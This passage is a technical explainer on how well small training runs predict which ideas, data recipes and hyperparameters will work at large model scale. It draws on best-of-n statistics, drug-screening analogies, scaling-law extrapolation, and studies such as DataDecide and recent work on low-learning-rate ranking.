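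1/(2 ln n) per cent

This is 0.05% when the group makes 10,000 runs and 0.11% when it makes a hundred. The rule is rough, and the exact figure at a hundred runs is about 0.14%, so the best runs are a little smaller than the rule suggests.

Anything that makes small runs more predictive moves the optimum towards them. If better methods raised r at 1,000 runs from 0.4 to 0.6, those runs would give a gain of 1.94, more than the hundred larger ones. An r of 0.54 would be enough to match them. Such improvements need not use more compute. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that lowering the learning rate of small runs made their ranking of training data agree much better with that of large, fully tuned runs.

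A larger budget moves the optimum toward larger runs. Suppose r at each run size stays as in the table. With ten frontier runs' worth of compute, a thousand runs at 1% and a hundred at 10% are about equally good. With a hundred frontier runs' worth, a thousand runs at 10% are better than ten thousand at 1% (2.9 versus 2.7). When only one idea can win, each additional idea is less likely to be the winner, so the group does better to spend more on judging ideas accurately. A company that can adopt every good idea would instead run more tests of the same size.

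The assumption that the group adopts only one winner can by itself determine which plan is best. Suppose instead that the group could adopt every good idea, that their effects added up, and that the average idea were neutral. Of the four plans, the one with the 10,000 smallest runs would then be best, because many slight improvements would outweigh one large one. If the average idea were harmful by an amount s, a hundred runs would again be best.

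The group also has to choose between larger runs and more repeats. It can't do this from r alone, because r reflects both seed noise and transfer error, and repeats reduce only seed noise. In the table, r is 0.4 for runs at 0.1% of frontier size, so the two kinds of error have a combined variance of 5.25 × s². The group could use its 1,000 runs of this size to test a hundred ideas ten times each. If all the error were seed noise, r would rise to 0.81 and the gain to 2.03, more than any plan in the table achieves. If all of it were transfer error, r would stay at 0.4 and the gain would be only 1.00. Testing the same hundred ideas once each at 1% of frontier size gives a gain of 1.76. Repeats are better only if seed noise makes up at least 89% of the error variance at the smaller size.

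### What drug screening found

Drug companies have faced a similar choice for decades, since they can test many candidate molecules cheaply in a dish or test a few in animals, which is more realistic. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and automated screening later cut the cost of testing each one to a tenth. Scannell and Bosley tried to explain why the cost of developing a new drug, after inflation, still rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

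In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate drug has a laboratory score and a true value in patients, and the two are correlated. The company takes forward the candidates that score above a threshold, and the model calculates what share of these would work. When good candidates were rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 often improved this share more than testing ten times as many candidates, and in some cases more than testing a hundred times as many. When the correlation was very low, testing even several orders of magnitude more candidates made little difference.

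The best-of-n formula gives a similar trade-off between r and the number of ideas. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the gain by 20%, while going from 1,000 ideas to 10,000 increases it by 19%.

Scannell and Bosley also modelled companies that apply several tests in a row. A tenth of all candidates were good enough, and a tenth could pass any one test. With one test whose correlation was 0.9, the company had to screen 14 candidates for each good one it found. With two tests at 0.7 it had to screen 33, and with three at 0.6 it had to screen 70. With four tests, it had to screen 22 if the correlations were 0.9 and about 739 if they were 0.3, and the share of passing candidates that were failures rose from 9% to 52%. The main results assume normal distributions, but other distributions often, though not always, gave similar results.

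The history of antibiotics fits the model. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, compares screens of a few hundred compounds in live animals around 1930 with screens of about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets around 2000. The early screens were more productive. Much else changed in those seventy years, so the comparison cannot show that validity was the cause. Scannell and Bosley hypothesise that the best laboratory models fell out of use because they led to good drugs, which left researchers with diseases whose models predict poorly. They criticise the usual explanation for the decline, that the easy drugs had already been found.

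The best-of-n formula predicts a loss from adding candidates only when each test has to become much less predictive to make room for them. Recent docking results are consistent with this. In docking, a computer program scores how well each molecule in a virtual library would fit a protein, and chemists make and test only the top scorers. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a library of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger library yielded more potent molecules, although the researchers tested only 34 from the smaller one. Both libraries used the same kind of scoring, so the researchers added candidates without losing validity, and the formula predicts a gain in that case. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites several other studies in which hit rates and potency improved with library size.

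The hardest part of applying this is estimating r. Scannell and colleagues point out that drug candidates rejected in the laboratory never reach patients, so nobody learns how many would have worked. Machine learning groups have the same problem with the ideas they drop. Scannell and colleagues add that confidently telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 would take a sample in the hundreds, even though the difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate that enters human trials.

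### When everyone uses the same proxy

If every small run overrates every idea by the same amount, the ranking does not change, though the group can still be led to replace an existing method with a worse one. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) notes that when the same judges score every model on a leaderboard, only a bias towards particular models can change the winner. In the formula for r, τ is therefore the spread of transfer errors between ideas, after the group has removed any error common to all of them.

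If ten researchers each test a hundred ideas on the same kind of small model, they have together done the work of one researcher who tests a thousand. E(n) rises from 2.51 for a hundred ideas to 3.24 for a thousand, but r stays the same, because testing more ideas doesn't reveal the proxy's errors on the earlier ones.

They could instead all test the same hundred ideas, each on a different proxy, such as a small model with another architecture or other training text. Whether this helps depends on how far the proxies make the same mistakes. If the transfer errors of k proxies have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average is

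τ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

which never falls below τ² × ρ. Arbuzov uses this formula for panels of judges. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while their random noise falls to 0.29 of one judge's. The panel becomes more confident and stays almost as biased as any one member.

The formula gives the following gains for ten researchers who share 1,000 runs at 0.1% of frontier size, assuming r is 0.4 and transfer error is the only error.

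| Use of the 1,000 runs | r | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ideas on one proxy | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| 100 ideas on ten proxies, error correlation 0 | 0.81 | 2.03 |
| 100 ideas on ten proxies, error correlation 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.27 |
| 100 ideas on ten proxies, error correlation 0.9 | 0.42 | 1.04 |

Using different proxies is worth giving up 900 ideas only if the correlation between the proxies' errors is below about 0.5. That may be hard to achieve, because all the proxies are small and many of their errors probably come from being small.

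Proxies that give different results can still be useful. Scannell and colleagues describe a dispute over drug tests on laboratory cancer cells. Critics complained that different sets of cells gave different results for the same drugs, and defenders replied that the results mostly matched. Scannell and colleagues argue that pooling the results would be more useful if the critics were right, because tools that always give the same results are redundant.

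Predictive validity can also vary between kinds of ideas, whereas the breeders' relation strictly applies to one population with one correlation. Suppose small runs predict the effects of changes to training data with an r of 0.9 and changes to architecture with an r of 0.4, and that the true effects of both kinds average zero and have the same spread. A data change measured at 1.5 × s has an expected true effect of 1.2 × s. An architecture change measured at 5 × s, more than three times as high, has an expected true effect of only 0.8 × s. A group that picks the highest score will therefore favour the kind of idea that its small runs predict least well.

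### Extreme errors and errors with a limit

With normal errors, testing more ideas at the same r always raises the expected gain, if only slightly. That can stop being true when errors have fat tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the scores that guide reinforcement learning from human feedback as true quality plus an independent error. It examines how the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error has sufficiently fat tails compared with true quality, the average falls back towards that of an answer picked at random, because extreme scores nearly always come from extreme errors. If the error has thin enough tails and true quality has no upper limit, the average keeps rising.

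Testing more ideas raises the score an idea needs to win, so it acts like a higher threshold. With fat-tailed transfer errors, the best of a million ideas could be worse at frontier scale than the best of a hundred, even if the runs were free. Faulty experiments are one likely source of such errors. A similar problem affects molecular docking, where a larger library is more likely to contain molecules that score well because of weaknesses in the scoring method, according to *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods*.

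When the true effects have fat tails instead, a spectacular result is more likely to be real, as it usually was in Bing's search experiments. A group that plans to test very many ideas therefore needs to know whether the true effects or the errors have fatter tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models looked mostly thin-tailed, but that is weak evidence about training runs.

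The errors may also depend on the true effect, which is sometimes harmless. If small runs exaggerated every effect twofold, the transfer error would be large but the ranking would be perfect. The formula for r in terms of s, τ and σ would no longer hold, but the gain would still be s × r × E(n), because that result needs only the correlation and normal distributions. Other dependence is worse than fat tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which poorer options tend to have larger errors, so that the worst options get the highest scores. Something similar could happen in training if a technique helped small models by limiting what they can learn, but the same limit held back large models.

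Small runs may also show nothing about an idea. König and colleagues observe that some abilities appear only above a certain scale. If an idea affects only such an ability, r is zero however many small runs the group makes.

Researchers can do more if they know the largest bias a small run can have. In *The Multi-fidelity Multi-armed Bandit*, Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016) analysed this case as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Each option has a full test that is right on average and smaller tests that use fewer resources but are biased by at most a known amount, ζ. Even after endless repeats, a smaller test can only place the true value within ζ of its average result.

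Their method repeats the cheap test on a promising option until the margin of error falls below a threshold, then moves to the next more costly test. With roughly normal noise, the threshold is ζ, the largest bias the cheap test could have, times the square root of the cheap test's cost divided by the next test's cost. If the next test costs a hundred times as much, the method repeats the cheap one until its margin of error is below a tenth of ζ. Cheap tests rule out options that would fall short even if bias had lowered their scores by the full ζ, which leaves the costly tests for options that cheap tests can't distinguish from the best. To apply this to training runs, a group would first have to estimate ζ by testing some ideas at both sizes, including ideas that did badly in the small runs.

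## How should one budget be spread over several run sizes?

A group that tests ideas at a single model size cannot see how their effects change as models grow. It can instead train a ladder, a series of models of increasing size, and compare methods by their extrapolated scaling laws.

If an idea's benefit shrinks steadily with scale, the curves from a ladder of runs will show it, and extrapolating them removes the part of the transfer error that follows the trend. Extrapolation also magnifies the noise in every measurement, but more runs reduce that noise, so a ladder is often worthwhile if the trend continues.

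A group also has to decide how many runs to make at each size. Lourie and colleagues derive an answer for a group that uses most of its runs to tune hyperparameters. At each size, the group tries random settings and keeps the lowest loss, then fits the scaling law to these lowest losses. The goal is the most accurate prediction at the target size, which may not come from the best fit to the runs.

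### How an error at one size moves the prediction

Suppose the group knows E, the irreducible loss in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, and subtracts it from every measured loss. The remainder should fall as a power of scale, which is a straight line on log-log axes, so the group can fit the law with ordinary linear regression.

Write u_j for the logarithm of size j, y_j for the logarithm of the remaining loss there, and u* for the logarithm of the target size. With K sizes, the predicted value at the target is a weighted sum of the measurements:

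prediction = h_1 × y_1 + h_2 × y_2 + … + h_K × y_K

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

Here ū is the average of the u_j, and S is the sum of their squared distances from ū. The weight h_j is called the leverage of size j. If the measurement at that size is too high by ε, the prediction is too high by h_j × ε.

For four sizes equally spaced on the logarithmic scale and a target one step beyond the largest, the leverages are −½, 0, ½ and 1, from smallest to largest. Too high a loss at the largest size tilts the line up and raises the prediction, while the same error at the smallest size tilts it down and lowers the prediction. At the second smallest size, the error doesn't change the prediction, because it raises the whole line but also tilts it down by just enough to cancel the rise at the target.

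The leverages grow with the distance to the target. Six steps beyond the largest size, they are −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, so the second smallest size affects the prediction again. If all four measurements are equally noisy, the prediction's standard deviation is about 1.2 times that of a single measurement when the target is one step away, and 3.4 times when it is six steps away.

### How many runs it takes to tune one size

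A training run may have seven or more hyperparameters, but near the best settings, many changes to them barely affect the loss. The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, is the number of independent directions in which moving away from the best settings noticeably changes the loss. Lourie, He and Cho (2025) introduced this measure in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* and tested the theory behind it with 1,024 runs on each of three tasks.

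Near the best settings, the loss rises with the square of the distance from them. Settings whose loss is within ε of the best therefore lie within a distance proportional to √ε in each of the γ directions, and they fill a share of the search space proportional to ε^(γ/2). With M random tries, the group can expect to hit a region that fills about 1/M of the space. Setting ε^(γ/2) proportional to 1/M gives the expected gap between the lowest loss found and the best possible one:

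ε ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Halving the gap takes 1.4 times as many runs if γ is 1, twice as many if γ is 2, and 2.8 times as many if γ is 3. In Lourie and colleagues' comparison of sizes that differ only in γ, a gap that takes 100 runs to reach when γ is 2 takes 14 when γ is 1 and 858 when γ is 3. Their tuning experiments suggest that γ falls towards 1 as models grow, so larger models need fewer tuning runs.

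### Dividing the budget

The group wants to minimise the total error that reaches the prediction, which is at most the sum of |h_j| × ε_j over all sizes. If one run at size j costs N_j, the sum of M_j × N_j must equal the budget. As with Netflix's pool of users, the best division is the one where an extra unit of compute would do equal good anywhere. That gives:

M_j = [2 × |h_j| × A_j / (γ_j × λ × N_j)]^(γ_j/(γ_j + 2))

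A_j reflects how widely losses vary between settings at that size. λ is the reduction in error from one more unit of compute, set so that the runs use up the budget. The exponent is ½ when γ is 2 and ⅓ when γ is 1. If everything else stays the same, a size whose runs each use four times as much compute therefore gets fewer runs, but more than a quarter as many, so it uses more compute in total.

In Lourie and colleagues' example, one run uses 1, 4, 16 or 64 units of compute at the four sizes. These amounts fit models that double in parameters at each step, such as 4, 8, 17 and 34 million, if training tokens grow in proportion. Lourie and colleagues assume that γ is 2 at the two smaller sizes and 1 at the two larger ones, and that the target is one step above the largest size. The table applies their formula to a budget of 739 units, assuming that losses vary equally widely at every size.

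| Cost of one run | Leverage | γ | Runs | Compute | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −½ | 2 | 63 | 63 | 9% |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | under 1% |
| 16 | ½ | 1 | 10 | 160 | 22% |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 512 | 69% |

The smallest size gets the most runs, because each run takes little compute and the higher γ makes tuning slower. The largest size gets the most compute, because an error there passes fully into the prediction. The second smallest size has no leverage, so the formula allocates nothing to it, but Lourie and colleagues keep a single run there to anchor the fit.

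Under the same assumptions, making an equal number of runs at every size would roughly double the maximum error, and giving every size equal compute would triple it. If the group instead skipped the ladder and tuned at the target size, where a run uses 256 units of compute, it could make only about three runs, and the expected gap would be more than twice the ladder's maximum error. So if the scaling law holds, a ladder can be worthwhile even for a target only one step away.

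### What the formula leaves out

The M^(−2/γ) rule does not account for seed noise. The lowest of many measured losses can fall below the true best loss, an effect called the winner's curse. Past some point, extra runs lower the best measured loss mostly through luckier seeds, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis no longer applies there.

This matters most with large budgets. In their own experiments, they tried between 826 and 934 settings at each of the four smaller sizes. With the same compute and the example's assumptions, the formula would give about 34,000 runs at the smallest size, to close a gap that seed noise would almost certainly hide. A group would do better to stop tuning once the gap is smaller than the noise, then retrain the best few settings with new seeds.

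The formula also counts only runs with settings close enough to the best for the theory to hold. For models of 4 million parameters, Lourie and colleagues took this region to be the best 7% or 8% of random settings, so getting the 63 runs in the table could require 800 or more runs in total. At 134 million parameters, the region covered up to half of all settings, so small runs save less compute than the compute used per run suggests.

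Finally, the group has to guess γ at each size before it starts, though it can check the guess afterwards. Lourie and colleagues left carrying out the procedure for future work. Their formula is a useful guide to which sizes should get compute, but nobody has yet shown that its exact numbers work better than a sensible guess.

### Why fitted curves diverge

The most serious assumption is that the group knows the irreducible loss, E. In practice it has to estimate E from the same runs, and the losses of small models are too far above E to determine it. The following hypothetical scaling laws have different values of E but give nearly the same losses at the four measured sizes.

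| Compute of one run | Loss if E is 1.5 | Loss if E is 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 3.63 | 3.61 |
| 16 | 3.31 | 3.29 |
| 64 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| 256 (predicted) | 2.81 | 2.83 |
| 1 million (predicted) | 1.99 | 2.22 |

In the measured range, the laws differ by at most 0.02, which imperfect tuning could easily hide. One step beyond that range they still nearly agree, but at a million units they differ by 0.23. A low E with a slow decline looks much like a high E with a fast decline until the curve begins to level off.

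Lourie and colleagues found the same pattern in real runs. They fitted several scaling laws, each to a different sample of 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger sizes, because the estimates of E varied greatly between samples. Comparing two methods by extrapolating far enough therefore amounts to comparing two poor estimates of E.

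The assumption made about E can reverse a decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a language model's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Over the sizes they trained, putting the layers before each block of computation ("pre-norm") worked better than putting them after ("post-norm"). When the curves were extrapolated, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design was allowed its own E, but not if both were assumed to share one. They preferred pre-norm, partly because it did better where they had data and partly because it was easier to tune.

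Uncertainty about the slope adds to the problem. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of this uncertainty on the forecast grows with the logarithm of the distance from the measured runs, and that changing the optimiser or the data can alter the curve. To check for this, the group can fit the curve without its largest size and see whether it predicts the result at that size.

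Shorter extrapolations can work well. Lourie and colleagues fitted only runs of 4 to 34 million parameters and predicted the loss at 268 million with a typical error of less than 0.005 bits per character. The larger size used about 64 times the compute of their largest fitted runs. They advise using a few widely separated sizes instead of many close together. The leverage formula supports this, since spreading the sizes out increases S, which reduces the effect of each error.

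### Choosing the next run from the results so far

A group can choose its runs one at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Spend Less, Fit Better*. After each result, their method finds several curves that fit the runs so far and measures how much their predictions differ at the target sizes. It then picks the run that should most reduce the uncertainty there, with a penalty for cost.

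They tested this on existing data from eight kinds of scaling experiment. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average of the true values. Fitting only the half of the runs that used the least compute gave an average R² of 0.32, and fitting only the half that used the most gave 0.61. The mix of runs the method chose gave 0.79, usually with about 10% of the compute needed for all the runs.

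Always choosing the remaining run that needed the least compute did badly on most tasks. Even fitting every available run gave an average of only 0.71, lower than the average for the chosen mix. Li and colleagues explain that no formula matches the real trend exactly, so many small runs can pull the curve towards a shape that suits small models rather than large ones. They warn that their method may fail if behaviour changes abruptly beyond the measured sizes.

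The best plan also depends on what the group wants to predict. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (Chen, Ament and colleagues, 2026) predicts the best hyperparameters for a large model instead of its loss. Its method also picks each run by how much uncertainty the run should remove per unit of compute, and it tends to favour small runs. In tests that included real language models of 9.4 to 600 million parameters, the method needed less than a tenth of the compute of a conventional grid search. Other methods, such as successive halving, drop weak candidates in stages. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) applies successive halving to scaling laws.

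### A test on recommender systems

Recommender systems predict what a user will click on or watch next. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) used ladders to judge more than 40 changes to such systems, then trained the changed models at full scale to check the ladders' predictions.

They start with a full-scale model whose loss they already know. For each proposed change, they train the changed model at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% scale and fit a power law without an irreducible loss term. The scatter of the five results around the curve gives the uncertainty of the full-scale prediction. From this they calculate the probability that the change will lower the full-scale loss by more than a chosen margin, such as 1%, and accept the change if this probability is above 90%.

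A run at half scale has half the parameters and half the training data, so it uses a quarter of the compute. The five runs together use

0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.55

or 55% of one full run. The saving depends on shrinking both the model and the data. If only the data shrank, the same five runs would use 150% of a full run.

If we treat scale as a single axis, the leverages of the five runs, from smallest to largest, are −0.60, −0.02, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.74. As in the ladder of four sizes, the second smallest run has almost no effect on the prediction. The largest run has the most effect and uses 45% of the compute.

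The largest set of results covers 30 changes to HSTU, a model that predicts which film a user will rate next. Eleven of them lowered the full-scale loss by more than 1%. Applying the 90% rule to the published probabilities gives these results.

| Scales of the runs | Compute (share of a full run) | Correct decisions out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 30% | 26 |
| 10% to 50% | 55% | 27 |
| 10% to 60% | 91% | 28 |

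Rejecting every change would have given 19 correct decisions. With five runs, the method found ten of the eleven good changes and wrongly accepted two others. One of these, a different way of calculating attention, was given a 91% chance of lowering the loss by more than 1%, but it raised the loss by 1.0%. The fifth and sixth runs each corrected only one decision, so a group with many ideas to test might prefer to stop at four.

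The success rate depends heavily on the 90% threshold, because seven of the ten good changes that passed had probabilities between 90% and 93%. A threshold of 95% would have accepted only three of the eleven good changes, though no bad ones.

The probabilities were less reliable for Wukong, a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. The changes had much smaller effects, so Chen and colleagues used a margin of 0.05%. Five runs gave the right decision for five of seven changes. For a new learning rate, the probability of an improvement was 0.1% after four runs and 99.3% after five. For a change to the model's attention, it fell from 92.2% to zero. Swings this large mean that the method badly understated the uncertainty, probably because it is hard to estimate how noisy the runs are from four or five points.

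The study also tested language models as recommenders. Adding each film's genre to the prompt made a Llama model worse when it had little training data but better at full scale, so a single small run would have been misleading. The ladder's estimated probability of an improvement was only 13% after four runs, then rose to 60% after five and 91% after six. Because only the amount of data changed in these tests, even five runs used more compute than testing the change at full scale. Adding genres to a much smaller Qwen model produced losses that did not follow a power law.

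These predictions extend only from half scale to full scale, or four times the compute of the largest run, whereas a frontier developer may need to extrapolate by a factor of thousands. The developer also may not know how its existing method would perform at the new scale, so it would have to predict the losses of both the existing method and the new one. Chen and colleagues do not report how often a single run at half scale, which uses less than half as much compute as the five runs together, would have led to the same decisions. That comparison matters because in DataDecide, a set of experiments on training data, fitted trends did not beat ranking the candidates at one small size.

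## How small can a run be when choosing training data?

Developers train language models on text from web pages, code, books and scientific papers. They have to choose which sources to include, how strictly to filter them and how many near-duplicates to remove. Researchers call one complete set of these choices a data recipe. Developers rarely train large models on the recipes they reject, but in *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained their largest models on all 25 recipes they compared.

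### Ranking 25 recipes at one small size

They trained models of 14 sizes on each recipe, from 4 million parameters to about 1 billion. They used three seeds for each combination of recipe and size, for a total of 1,050 models, but stopped the second and third runs early at sizes below the largest. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter. One run at the largest size, which served as the target, took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. They scored each model by its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

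The 25 recipes make 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the recipe that wins at a small size also wins at the target size, and guessing would give 50%. Ranking the recipes with models of 150 million parameters gave a decision accuracy of about 80%. By the compute rule, each of those runs used 1.9% as much compute as a target run. Each tenfold increase in compute raised decision accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Stopping larger models partway through training gave about the same decision accuracy as fully training smaller ones with the same compute.

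A decision accuracy of 80% is better than it sounds, because mistakes are most likely between recipes that perform almost equally well. If the scores follow normal distributions, then

decision accuracy = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

where r is predictive validity, so 80% corresponds to an r of 0.81. A group that adopted the winner of 25 such runs would on average get 81% of the improvement over the average recipe that perfect knowledge would bring. The figure depends on how much the recipes differ, however. If their true effects were half as varied and the errors stayed the same, r would fall to 0.57 and decision accuracy to 69%. A developer comparing slightly different filters for one good corpus may be in that position.

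Some tests were far easier to predict than others. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the small runs gave useful rankings with 100,000 times less compute than a target run. For HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, decision accuracy stayed flat until the runs reached a certain size and then rose. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the rankings were better than guesses only when they came from partly trained models of the target size.

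Much of this difference comes from seed noise and from how widely a test spreads the recipes' scores. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between recipes by the noise within runs, using DataDecide models of 60 million to 750 million parameters. Across tests, this ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while neither the spread nor the noise alone predicted it well. A group can calculate the ratio from its small runs and drop the tests that separate its recipes poorly. The ratio cannot be used to detect transfer error, since it includes no information from the target size.

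Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating a trend from several model sizes. Most of them first predicted a recipe's loss from compute and then its accuracy from the loss. None gave better decisions than ranking the recipes at a single size with the same compute. The standard version's predictions of the target accuracy were off by about three percentage points on average, too much to separate recipes that differ by one or two. Ranking at a single size can't show whether one recipe will overtake another as models grow. The fitted trends often crossed, but noise makes it hard to tell which crossings were real. The high accuracy of single-size rankings suggests that few of them mattered.

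### How far the losses agree

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, compared losses instead of test scores. They trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten sets of training text. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods produced the other four. For each of six test sets, they calculated the correlation between a small model's loss and the 760-million-parameter reference model's loss across the ten training sets.

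Models with 57 million parameters generally tracked the reference model well, although training one took 175 times less compute. Models with 40 million parameters took 370 times less, and their losses agreed poorly with the reference model's on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, but well on the other four test sets. The study therefore found a lower limit on model size only for SQuAD and TriviaQA. The models differed less in size than in compute, and even the smallest had only 19 times fewer parameters than the reference model.

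High correlations are also easier to reach when the training sets are very different, such as Wikipedia and a general sample of the web. Khaddaj and colleagues found a tighter limit on how small the model can be for a finer task, estimating how much each piece of text would help with a particular test. The reference model then trains on the pieces estimated to help most. The benefit began to shrink once the small model used a quarter of the reference model's compute. Even so, the smallest models they tried for this, with 125 million parameters, chose much better text than random selection did.

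Individual datasets can depart from the general pattern. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares well-known datasets by training models of 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. The ranking of the ordinary web datasets barely changed with model size, and the gaps between them widened. But MixtureVitae, a different kind of dataset, rose from near the bottom of the ranking at 130 million parameters to the middle at 1.7 billion. A group using only the smallest models would probably have dropped it.

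### Why a lower learning rate helps

DataDecide used the same hyperparameters for every recipe at a given model size. But a developer who has chosen a recipe then tunes the hyperparameters to suit it, so recipes should be compared each at its own best settings.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* gives an example in which a small change in learning rate reverses the ranking of two datasets. The researchers trained models of 125 million parameters on DCLM, a widely used web corpus, and on a version with more of the repetitive text removed. DCLM gave a lower loss and better test scores at one ordinary learning rate, but the other version did better on both measures at a slightly higher rate.

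They then tested 23 recipes, which included different mixtures of sources, quality filters and rules for removing duplicates. The small models came in three designs and had 70 million or 125 million parameters. The target models had up to 1 billion parameters, and the researchers tuned them separately for each recipe. The study took more than 20,000 training runs.

At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between the small models' results and the target's was below 0.75. At learning rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three designs. If the scores follow normal distributions, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%. A group that took only the top few recipes from small runs at the usual learning rates could end up with a target loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe would give. With low learning rates, that gap was close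 to zero.

The explanation starts with a single training step. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a training step moves the parameters the opposite way. Write g for the gradient on the training text, v for the gradient on the text used for evaluation, H for the curvature of the evaluation loss and η for the learning rate. Then:

change in evaluation loss ≈ −η × (v · g) + (η²/2) × (gᵀHg)

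The first term is the benefit to the evaluation text from a step that helps on the training text. The second is usually a penalty for moving too far along a curved loss surface. Making the learning rate η ten times smaller cuts the benefit to a tenth but the penalty to a hundredth, so at low learning rates the ranking depends almost entirely on how well the training text matches the evaluation text.

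Suppose recipe A has a v · g of 1 and a curvature term gᵀHg of 10, while recipe B has 0.8 and 4. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step reduces the loss by 0.05 with A and 0.06 with B, so B looks better. At 0.01, the reductions are 0.0095 and 0.0078, so A looks better. Careful tuning of the large model also limits the curvature penalty, so the ranking of recipes on that model should resemble the ranking at a low learning rate.

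This argument covers one step, while a training run has thousands. The researchers also proved a theorem for random-feature models, which are networks in which only the last layer learns. If such a network is wide enough and the learning rate is low enough, it will very probably rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide network would. Language models are much more complicated, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory.

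The researchers recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The resulting small models perform poorly, but that doesn't matter if the group only needs to rank them. Since the improvement didn't require larger runs, poor tuning probably caused some of the apparent transfer error in ordinary small runs.

### Mixtures and repeated text

Developers also choose how much text to take from each source. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe how they did this for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained many small models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts performance from the proportions, and used the mixture with the best predicted performance.

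One study trained small models and 1-billion-parameter target models on the same data mixtures, then scored each model by the probability it gave to correct answers on 52 tests. The rank correlation between the small models' scores and the targets' scores was about 0.89 for small models with 15 million parameters or more, but only 0.73 for those with 1 million, a size that an earlier method had recommended. The researchers chose 30 million parameters for their small models.

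Such a run uses about 0.09% of the target run's compute. The number of runs required grows in proportion to the number of sources, and the method uses three times as many runs as sources, plus three. For the 24 topics in the main experiments, that is 75 runs, which together use about 7% of the compute of one target run. However, the test of small models only covered targets of up to 1 billion parameters, so the use of the method for Olmo 3 does not show that the best mixture stays the same up to 32 billion.

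Good text is scarce, so developers often train on the same text several times. Small runs can mislead about how many repetitions to use, even when the target model has little more than twice as many parameters. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment on text derived from Wikipedia. Models with 35 million parameters had a lower average loss with 36 repetitions than with 24. At 80 million parameters, the average loss was 0.139 lower with 24 repetitions than with 36.

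The order reverses when the losing option's gain from moving to the larger model exceeds the gap between the two options on the small model. This is transfer error, so running more seeds would not have prevented it. The low-learning-rate method has not solved this problem either, since its experiments used each text only once. Chen and colleagues avoid the worst cases by limiting how often any source may repeat.

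### Abilities that small models lack

A model can improve for a long time before its test scores rise. Suppose that solving a maths problem takes 50 tokens, that every token must be right, and that a model has the same chance of getting each one right. If a small model trained on one dataset has an 80% chance per token, it solves 0.001% of problems. If a small model trained on another dataset has an 85% chance, it solves 0.03%. Both would probably score zero on a test of 500 problems, but their average losses per token would be 0.22 and 0.16, a difference that is easy to measure. Large models with chances of 98% and 99% per token would score 36% and 61%.

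Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because accuracy measures only whether the model gives the right answer the highest probability. Better data may raise that probability without making it the highest. Khaddaj and colleagues found that some small models did no better than guessing on HellaSwag and COPA, a test of cause and effect, but their losses on these tests still agreed closely with the reference model's.

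Magnusson and colleagues compared ranking small models by accuracy with ranking them by four measures based on probabilities. The simplest of these is the average probability a model assigns to the right answer. With about 0.01% of the target's compute, enough for a model of roughly 10 million parameters, such measures gave decision accuracies above 80% on HellaSwag, ARC, MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), and the programming tests MBPP and HumanEval. On the two programming tests, ranking small models by accuracy was little better than guessing.

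The total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, predicted about as well as the probability of the right one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may reflect how much text on the subject the model has seen. This could explain why both measures work best in very small runs. Once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy tended to predict better.

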